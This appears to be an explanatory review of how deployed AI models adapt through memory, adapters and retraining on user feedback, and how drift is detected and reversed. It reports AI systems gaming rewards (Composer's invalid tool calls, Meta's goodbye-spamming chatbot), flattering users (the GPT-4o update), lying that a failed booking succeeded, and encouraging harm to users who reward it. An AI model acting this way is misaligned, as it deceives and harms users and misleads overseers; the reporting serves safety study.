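# Assistive AI models that keep adapting to their users: who may update them, how drift is detected, and how changes are undone

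## What can change in an assistant after it is deployed?

An assistive model is a machine-learning model that helps a particular person do a task, such as moving a cursor, writing code or making a diagnosis. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. In deployment, people use the trained model. A frozen model stays exactly as it was at release. Many assistants are no longer frozen. Some store facts about their users, some refit themselves to new signals, and some receive new weights from their developer several times a day. Adaptation is any lasting change in a deployed model's behaviour that results from its use, whether the change is made to weights, memory, prompts or settings.

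A person can move a computer cursor by tensing the muscles of one forearm. Electrodes on the skin record the muscles' electrical activity, and a decoder, the algorithm that turns recorded signals into commands, converts it into movement on the screen. A frozen decoder keeps the same mapping from muscle to cursor even as the electrodes slip, the muscles tire, and the person discovers which contractions work best. An adapting decoder refits itself to recent signals, which can keep the cursor accurate but means the person is practising on a device that keeps changing. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on implants that decode attempted speech from brain activity, reports that decoders can lose performance over time and need recalibration, a refit to current data that makes the outputs accurate again. It also reports that users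 alter their neural strategies in response to what the decoder does.

A frozen chat assistant starts every conversation from the same state. Persistent memory, which is stored text about a user or past tasks that the assistant retrieves in later sessions, can change its responses even if its weights stay the same. For example, a woman who mentioned in March that she is vegetarian gets different recipes in June.

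A clinical risk score can become inaccurate whether or not it is updated after deployment. Suppose a hospital model estimates each patient's chance of developing sepsis within a day, and nurses respond to any score above 20 per cent. A frozen version applies the same formula for years while the patients, laboratory tests and treatments change. An adapting version refits itself to recent admissions, but its earlier scores have affected those patients' outcomes. When a high score prompts early antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the records show a high score with no sepsis. A model retrained on those records learns to treat such patients as low-risk. Statisticians use the term performativity for cases where a model's output changes the outcome that people later judge it on.

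Drift is gradual movement of behaviour or performance away from a stated reference, whether or not anyone intended it. The reference is usually a saved version of the model, called the reference version, which engineers compare with later ones. Even a frozen model's performance can drift because of distribution shift, in which the data it receives in use come to differ from the data it learned from. In coupled change, the user and the model each adjust to the other. The cursor case involves coupled change as well as slipping electrodes. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that altering the timing or accuracy of an interface's feedback can change the user's brain signals, even when the task is the same. An engineer who improves the decoder may therefore alter the data that the improvement relied on.

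### The parts that can change

Most large assistants run on shared weights, one set of numbers that serves every user. Developers used to replace these every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor, which makes software for programmers, can now do so as often as every five hours.

An adapter is a small module of extra weights added to a frozen model. The common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W is 2,000 by 2,000, retraining it means adjusting 4 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 2,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 2,000, so the adapter has only 32,000 numbers to adjust for that matrix. This small size makes it practical for an operator to train and store a separate adapter for each user.

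Persistent memory is stored outside the model's weights, often in several places at once. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that the system saved from it, and telling the assistant not to mention something leaves the original source in place.

Prompts and tool settings are the standing instructions an operator or user gives the model, the list of tools it may call, and what it may do with them. A decision threshold is the cut-off at which a score triggers an action, like the 20 per cent in the hospital. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a conceptual framework for running language models in production, observes that any system which answers some requests and passes on others has a threshold, even if it is hidden in a prompt or a business rule. Someone can therefore change the threshold without changing the model's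 version number.

| Part | How fast it can change | Whom a change affects | Does a saved copy exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Months between releases; as little as five hours at Cursor | Every user of the model | Yes, if the developer keeps old versions |
| Adapter | At each scheduled round of training | One user, or the group that shares it | Only if the operator archives it before the next round overwrites it |
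| Persistent memory | During a conversation, or in the background between conversations | Usually one user; a whole organisation where colleagues share a memory | Sometimes; ChatGPT has a version history for saved memories on some plans |
| Prompts and tool settings | As soon as someone saves an edit | Everyone on that configuration, or one user for personal instructions | Only if someone keeps earlier versions |
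| Decision threshold | At once | Everyone whose score falls between the old and new cut-offs | Easy to record as a number, easy to lose inside a prompt |

The last column matters for rollback, which returns the model, or part of it, to a saved earlier state. Rolling back one part does not change the others, so if a developer restores last month's weights, the assistant still has this month's memories and prompts. Rollback does not change the user either, and someone who has spent six weeks learning a new cursor decoder may control the old one badly when it is restored. A reset is a planned return of the user and the model together to a working state, and it may include retraining the user. Update authority is the power to approve a changed version for use, and to stop or reverse the change. Different people can hold this authority for different parts of the same assistant. For example, the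 developer may control the shared weights, an employer the prompts, and the user some of the memory.

### Fast memory and slow learning

An assistant's weights change through further training. The kind that matters most for live use is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a score called the reward signal. For a coding assistant, the score might rise when a programmer keeps a suggested edit and fall when she deletes it. The data are on-policy if they come from the version of the model being trained. Reactions to an older version are less informative because the current model may no longer do what those users were reacting to.

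Training on new material can also make a model worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because old and new skills share the same weights. An assistant that learns one firm's coding style may get worse at a programming language the firm never uses, and nobody there would notice.

Abbas and colleagues propose separating learning by speed. Recent facts, preferences and the state of current tasks go into a fast memory outside the model, where a person can correct or delete a single item without retraining anything. Patterns that prove stable may later justify changing the weights, but such changes should be rarer and accompanied by regression tests, which check that old abilities survive. Between the two they put a layer of governance, with rules on what may enter memory, which requests may retrieve it, where each item came from and when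 it expires. They take the division from a neuroscience theory that the brain stores episodes quickly and consolidates general knowledge slowly. The paper argues by analogy and has no experiments, but the case for reversibility doesn't depend on the analogy, because deleting a line of text is easier than finding its effect among billions of weights. Changes that are easy to reverse can still do harm, however, since an assistant's behaviour can drift through its memory alone.

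*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns a user's preferences using only the fast layer, its written memory. In the paper's running example, the agent does not know what Kate drinks, so it asks her and stores "Coke". When it brings her Coke again while she is sleepy, she explains that she prefers tea at such times. Later her taste changes to coffee. The agent relies on its notes and confidently brings tea, then rewrites the memory after she corrects it.

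Asking questions in advance can't prevent that last error, because the agent is confident and so doesn't ask. Liang and colleagues show this formally. Suppose preferences change at most K times over T tasks, and no task is ambiguous given what the agent believes. An agent that never uses corrections after acting makes errors in proportion to T, while one that updates after its first error following each change makes on the order of K errors, however large T is. The proof assumes that feedback reveals the right action, but a real user may drink the tea without comment, which gives the agent nothing to learn from.

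### A system that uses both

*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) combines an adapter for each user with a store of past interactions. The design is based on the premise that most of what a person types is not evidence of a lasting change in what they want, so an adapter that trains on everything will learn a lot of noise. The system works in periods, and at the end of each one it goes through the new interactions, each a request paired with the text the user actually wrote.

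1. It scores every interaction for novelty. Let B be the probability that the frozen base model gives to the user's text, and A the probability under the same model with the user's current adapter, both as averages per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The score is (log B − log A) + α log B, with α set to 1. The bracket is large when the adapter predicts the text worse than the base model does, a sign that the adapter has not yet learned this habit. The last term marks down text that the base model finds implausible, so that gibberish doesn't count as a new preference.
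2. It keeps the 30 per cent of interactions with the highest scores and trains the adapter on those alone, starting from the adapter's weights at the end of the previous period.
3. It scores the selected interactions again, together with those already in the store, using the updated adapter. Up to 50 that the adapter still handles worst stay in the store, which Kim and Kim call a replay buffer.
4. When a new request arrives, it looks up the two most relevant items in the store and discards any below a relevance cut-off. If something remains, the model computes its next-token probabilities twice, with and without the retrieved text, and averages the two equally. If nothing remains, the adapter works alone.

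In an example with invented numbers, a habit the adapter has already learned has a log B of −2.0 and a log A of −1.5, so it scores −2.5. A new habit with a log B of −2.0 and a log A of −2.4 scores −1.6. Garbled text with a log B of −6.0 and a log A of −7.0 would look more novel than the new habit by the bracket alone, but the last term lowers its score to −5.0, so the new habit ranks first.

Kim and Kim tested SPRInG on paper abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 shoppers, with each person's history split into five periods. They compared the model's text with what each person wrote next using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. On abstracts, SPRInG averaged 0.350, the best rival method 0.337, and the base model without personalisation 0.301. On reviews, the figures were 0.326, 0.312 and 0.302.

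The comparisons within the experiment are more informative than the lead over competing methods. An adapter trained on all of a researcher's interactions scored 0.300, no better than having no adapter. Training on a random 30 per cent gave 0.312 and on the top-scoring 30 per cent 0.324, so about half of the gain from selection came from training on less data. On reviews, selecting by novelty score hardly beat selecting at random (0.313 against 0.312). Retrieval then raised the abstracts score from 0.324 to 0.351, a slightly larger gain than the adapter's. Learning more from the user did not always improve the fit. When one method kept training each researcher's adapter on the accumulated history, its score fell from 0.319 in the first test period to 0.282 in the fourth, below the unpersonalised base model's 0.298.

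Kim and Kim checked that the users' writing changed over time. Between the first and last periods, the measured features of abstracts moved 1.9 to 7.1 times as far as random variation within the same person's writing would predict, and those of reviews moved 2.2 to 4.3 times as far. They do not call all of this a change in preference, since a researcher who moves to a new subject will use new words. The test also covers only one side of coupled change, because these people wrote their abstracts and reviews without SPRInG's help and the model's output could not influence what they wrote next.

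### Which assistants learn from use today

Chat assistants adapt to their users mainly through memory. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT, which were notes the system wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025, it added a background process that draws on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes a more capable version that keeps revising what the assistant remembers about the user. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. The user no longer has to ask for such changes and may not see them happen, because ChatGPT shows only a high-level summary of its memory, which can leave out details.

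This kind of memory works by storing information and retrieving it later. Training is a separate way to change the assistant and has its own setting. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business, education or healthcare workspaces. One conversation can therefore add to a private memory that is active the next day and also help train a later model that everyone uses.

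Business software can share a memory among colleagues. Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory* describes a demonstration in which a user complains that an agent's count of orders looks too high. A language model drafts a possible explanation, a person responsible for the data confirms that the agent should have left out test orders, and the system stores the rule without changing the model's weights. A different user then asks about another period and gets the correct count of 5,451 orders instead of 5,734. This is a vendor's example on synthetic data, but it shows how one user's complaint can change a colleague's answers, and how a person can review a correction before it is stored.

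Cursor has disclosed that it updates shared model weights using data from live use. It does this for its coding agent, Composer, and for the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains that the edit model is trained on which suggestions people accept and reject. Cursor's disclosure doesn't show how common such retraining is elsewhere, since a developer can retrain on live use without announcing each new version.

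## How does learning from users' reactions pull an assistant off course?

When a programmer accepts a suggested edit, Cursor records that she accepted it, but not whether the edit was any good. She may find a bug in it a week later. Developers want an assistant that benefits its users, but they can't record benefit directly, so they record something related to it, such as a thumbs-up, a copied answer or an edit that stays in the file. A reward signal built from such reactions is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer cares about. Training raises the proxy whether or not the benefit rises. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward through behaviour that the reward's designers did not want.

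*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) formalizes part of the problem. For each response, Y\* is whether the user liked it and T is whether the user reacts at all. The developer observes only Y, such as a click on the copy button, which depends on both Y\* and T. A user who found an answer useful and closed the window therefore leaves the same record as one who found it useless. Even if the developer knew Y\* perfectly, an assistant trained on it could still go off course, because people sometimes prefer answers that are bad for them.

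### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta measured what happens when a chatbot is trained to earn a particular reaction from users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a response, and about one response in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, a second model that scores responses, to estimate the probability that a response would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly to earn hearts, the reward model's average score closely tracked the change in hearts from real users (a correlation of 0.95).

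The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward had a weight of 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
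|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often give one as they end a pleasant conversation. The model learned this association, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not finished talking. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

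The 28 per cent rise was from about 10 hearts per 10,000 responses to about 13, so nearly everyone who used the more cheerful chatbot had expressed no view on it. The reward model's earlier accuracy gave no protection either, because Han and colleagues had measured that accuracy on chatbots that were not yet training against the reward model.

### Why a small bias grows

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to affirm what a user believes or feels when it ought to disagree. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases it. In RLHF, people's choices between responses supply the reward. In the idealised form of this training, the new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the response's reward and β sets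 how strongly rewards change the probabilities.

Suppose a user states a wrong date, and the original model agrees in 20 per cent of its answers. If agreeing earns one point more than correcting the date, training with β = 1 raises that share to 40 per cent, and β = 2 raises it to 65 per cent. If the original model had learned the date well and agreed in only 1 per cent of its answers, training with β = 1 would raise that share to just 2.7 per cent. The example is invented, but the increases follow from the paper's general result. The change in the rate of agreement equals the covariance, under the original model, between agreeing and e^(βr), divided by the rescaling constant. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than corrections do.

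Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models meet this condition. They took factual questions, added a hint from the user suggesting a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Optimisation can therefore make a model either more flattering or more truthful, depending on which responses the reward model scores higher. The theory assumes unlimited feedback data and exact optimisation, which no developer has.

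The paper also conjectures that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since a rater who shares a mistaken belief will mark down an answer that corrects it. Thumbs-up ratings in a chat window come from the person who wrote the prompt. The paper does not test the conjecture, but a later study has some relevant evidence.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses in three collections of human preferences. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right, so these results only weakly support the idea that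 people simply reward flattery. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators across five countries to study diverse values. This difference is consistent with users rewarding agreement more than recruited annotators do, but it doesn't prove it, because the collections also differ in their conversations and instructions.

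### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update with this fault to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers often test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one new version. The candidates for April included better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data, and one added another reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

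Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Reinforcement learning with several rewards optimises their weighted total, so a response that loses points on one reward can still score higher overall by gaining points on another. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a flattering response could make up for points lost on other rewards through the thumbs-up ratings it was expected to receive.

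OpenAI called this account an early assessment, said that each change "may have played a part", and described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. It had seen cases in which memory, the stored information about a user, made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports a test that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The suspicion about memory is at least plausible, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 other models, placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

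The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before release. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward had trained the model to improve the same kind of thumbs ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that the model was better in any other way.

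Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand for OpenAI said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' subjective impressions against the update's favourable figures. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call".

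The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called a user's deliberately absurd business idea genius and said it was worth putting $30,000 of their own money into.

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions, which quickly mitigated much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that free users were fully back on the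 old version and that paying users would follow. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

### Cursor's coding models

Cursor retrains on users' reactions far more often than OpenAI did, and has described both the method and its failures. For Tab, its edit-suggestion model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next step. Jackson and colleagues illustrate Tab's reward with a simple version, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model gets a higher expected reward by showing nothing when p is below 25 per cent.

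The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. If both versions had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, these figures imply that the number accepted hardly changed. Programmers would then have gained mostly by seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. Because each cycle takes five hours, the data is on-policy or nearly so, meaning that it comes from the version being trained. This lowers the risk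 of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measure users' reactions, which don't always reflect the quality of an edit, since a programmer may keep one because she hasn't read it.

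During training, Composer learned two ways to exploit its reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to open a file or work in a terminal. Cursor had been discarding any training example that contained an invalid call, so these examples brought neither reward nor penalty. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and the agent has a 30 per cent chance of success. A real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

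The second concerned risky edits. Part of the reward came from the code that Composer changed, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, which made the fault harder to recognise. But the reward never made asking another question a worse choice than editing, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

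In both cases, Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by giving a response that scored zero. Tab also scores zero when it stays silent, but its designers had chosen when staying silent should be the better choice.

A single score for a long task also does little to correct isolated mistakes, because one invalid tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. To address this in a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a written hint at the faulty step, such as a list of the tools that exist. The hint changes the model's probabilities, and Cursor trains the model towards the changed probabilities for that step alone.

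### Do real users expose the fault?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition.

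That last step assumes that the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking happens where it doesn't. GPT-4o also poses a difficulty for the rest of the argument, because users in the A/B tests liked the faulty version and their approval helped to get it released. Wider use exposed the fault within days, as Cursor's argument predicts, but OpenAI found it by looking at more than the scores that had favoured the launch. Cursor caught the clarifying questions by monitoring, and its post does not credit user complaints. In both cases, the useful check was information other than the scores that training had been raising.

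Users can also spot a bad answer more easily in coding, because they can see when the code crashes. Someone who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may be happy with the answer for months.

Meta used a check of this kind on its chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, which learned mainly from the preferences of trained annotators. The team considered users' reactions too noisy to be the main reward, and in the end used predictions of two of them, a thumbs-up and a continued conversation, only to select training examples. For version 12, the reward model scored the new responses above the old ones in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on users' prompts. Successful versions usually scored between 50 and 65 per cent. On internal testers' prompts, the figure for version 12 was only 43.7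 per cent. In a week-long A/B test, the depth of engagement, which measures how much active users use the product, fell by 2.9 per cent.

Version 12 had learned to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, but in a region where its scores were unreliable. Meta now treats an unusually high score as a warning and keeps scores below 65 per cent, aiming for 60. This can detect a chatbot that people use less than the score predicts, but not one that they use more and would be better off without, because engagement is the measure of success.

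Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied users who approve of responses that harm them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its responses positively or negatively. They then trained the model to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with new conversations.

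In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and the model learned to encourage the users who would reward it for doing so.

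The therapy result held even when only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Average ratings, or a spot check of a few hundred conversations, could easily miss this fault. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it, as the model's scores were no different from the original model's.

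Repairs had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Safety training did improve benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about success, but it learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

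These experiments used simulated users whose weaknesses were written in by the researchers, who call one of their four settings unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people rate answers this way. The later trial with real users, by Han and colleagues, found a milder version of the problem, with too many goodbyes and a drop in helpfulness. That trial compared average rates across users and kinds of conversation, and harm confined to 2 per cent of people might barely change those averages.

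## Can an assistant drift when its weights stay fixed?

In the cases so far, training on users' reactions changed a model's weights, but an assistant can also drift through its memory alone. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the response of an assistant with memory as y = π_θ([x; M(x)]), where x is the request, M(x) is the text the system retrieves from memory for that request, and π_θ is the model with weights θ. Freezing the model fixes θ but not M(x), so the response to the same request can still change.

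### How the loop works

*Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a library of written skills while its model's weights stay fixed. For each task, the agent retrieves a relevant skill, acts on it, and uses the result to revise the library it will use for the next task.

Suppose a customer-service agent has two kinds of note in its memory. It offers a refund 90 per cent of the time when it retrieves "refunds earn five stars" and 10 per cent of the time when it retrieves "check the receipt first". If it retrieves a refund note for one request in five, it offers refunds to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26 per cent, of customers. Each refund that earns a high rating adds another refund note, so the agent retrieves such notes more often. Once it retrieves them for four requests in five, it offers refunds to 74 per cent of customers. In this invented example, the agent's behaviour changes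 a great deal even though the model's response to each note stays the same.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw something similar when they ran a customer-service agent through 100 rounds with simulated users, testing it on 10 queries after every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. This is a plausible cause of the change, though ten queries are too few to measure its size precisely.

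The stored text can change in meaning. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term semantic drift for the errors that build up when a system repeatedly summarises its own notes. "Sometimes enjoys spicy food" might become "likes spicy food" and then "wants spicy food".

Some agents also write and save their own tools. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks, such as unpacking a harmless archive and then one that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models and 25 pairs, the second task ended unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average. In about half of those cases the saved tool was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. This test shows that an agent can carry a flaw from one task to the next, but without an earlier measurement, it cannot show that the agent became less safe.

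### Reasoning with and without a user profile

In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts about a user change a model's reasoning on questions where those facts should not matter. They collected 422 questions on subjects such as careers, money and ethics. None had a single correct answer, and three human annotators agreed that the answer should not depend on who was asking. Each model answered with no memory, then again with a short user self-description before the question. The descriptions covered ten attributes, including age, occupation and disability.

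A separate language model labelled each step of the written reasoning with the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or getting a task done. Fang and colleagues then compared the sequence of labels for the original reasoning with the sequence for the new reasoning. One of their measures, dynamic time warping, lines up the two sequences with as few mismatches as possible and scores the share of steps that still differ. If the original reasoning is labelled protective, protective, practical and the new reasoning is labelled personal, protective, practical, one step in three differs, so the score is 0.33. A second measure also counts how often each value appears.

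A model's reasoning varies somewhat when it answers the same question twice, so the experiment needed controls. Fang and colleagues added meaningless filler (spaces or punctuation) as a negative control and a major life event, such as a bereavement or a serious illness, as a positive control. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, life events raised the time-warping score 77.8 per cent above the model's ordinary variation. Filler raised it by 11.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

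They report the effect of the self-descriptions as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Across the four models, d ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score with a self-description is higher than 64 per cent of scores from ordinary variation when d is 0.35, and higher than 84 per cent when d is 0.98. The effects were largest in Qwen3-4B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and roughly half as large in GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. The final answers often still looked plausible, so someone who read nothing else could miss the change.

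Fang and colleagues tried to reduce the drift by training three small models, which does change the weights. One method rewarded reasoning that stayed close to a reference answer, and the other trained the model to prefer answers that ignored the irrelevant description. In the best version of Gemma2-2B, the time-warping score fell from 0.309 to 0.186. In the best version of Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.242 to 0.204, but the score on a strict instruction-following test also fell, from 52.9 to 46.8 per cent. On Phi-4-mini, the reward method raised human ratings of helpfulness, but the share of answers that were not distracted by the description fell by 15.4 points.

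Some of the improvement may also have come from better-formatted answers. On Qwen3-4B, rewarding stable reasoning alone lowered the time-warping score by at most 0.007, while adding a reward for the answer's format lowered it by up to 0.018.

Each of these tests used a single question and answer. They show that stored facts can change a model's reasoning immediately, but not whether the change grows over months of use. They also measure the reasoning a model writes out, which may differ from the computation that produced its answer.

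### What happens as memory grows

Measuring change over time takes more than counting mistakes each month. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The assistant's violations, such as leaking private information, accumulated. A version with no memory also accumulated violations, because the emails became more numerous and sensitive as the company approached collapse.

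Al-Tawaha and colleagues separated the two causes by keeping the test questions fixed and varying only the memory. They replayed the first 200 interactions, tested the assistant on 40 questions without letting it store them, then repeated this with the first 400, and so on. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the response was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the assistant had retrieved.

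They applied this method to eight memory designs, using the Enron emails and two synthetic workplaces (a medical practice and a university registrar), each with about 4,000 interactions. The rate of memory-induced violations generally rose as memory grew. In the synthetic workplaces, it reached roughly 30 to 50 per cent for designs that searched widely through old material. A design that kept only recent exchanges stayed mostly between 10 and 20 per cent. The upward trend remained when the researchers shuffled the interactions, so it depended more on how much the assistant had stored than on the order of the interactions.

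Summaries caused another problem. In one example, the assistant read two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a different employee £25,000, and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which was in neither email.

These percentages don't estimate how often such assistants fail in ordinary use, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose the test questions from those that had caused a violation in at least one memory design during a pilot. A random sample showed the same upward trend, but at lower rates.

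They also tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which an agent works inside a user's computer and keeps its memory in plain text files. In each of 20 tests, the agent had saved a note describing a task that would expose a planted password or other credential if carried out. The researchers then added between zero and 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversations to its memory. Violations rose with the amount of added text in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Haiku's rate rose most steeply and Opus's least. GPT-5.4 reached 10 per cent on OpenClaw and 30 per cent on SecLaw, so the platform mattered as well as the model. No agent flagged the exposure as unsafe.

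Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text drew attention away from safety instructions and that its frequent references to configurations made handling credentials seem routine. Their experiment increased the length of the text and the number of these references together, so it can't show which mattered more.

### Agents that learn from their own successes

Zhao and colleagues did separate the effect of length from that of content, in a different setting. Their agents completed harmless web tasks, saved notes on how they had done so, and then received harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37 per cent of the harmful requests without the notes and 51 per cent with them. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38 per cent, so most of the increase came from the content of the notes.

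The notes contained nothing harmful, but they described how to finish tasks and not when to refuse them. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests more often.

Shao and colleagues found a larger change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had succeeded. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. When the agent was told to treat memories as references and decide independently, that share fell to 13.1 per cent.

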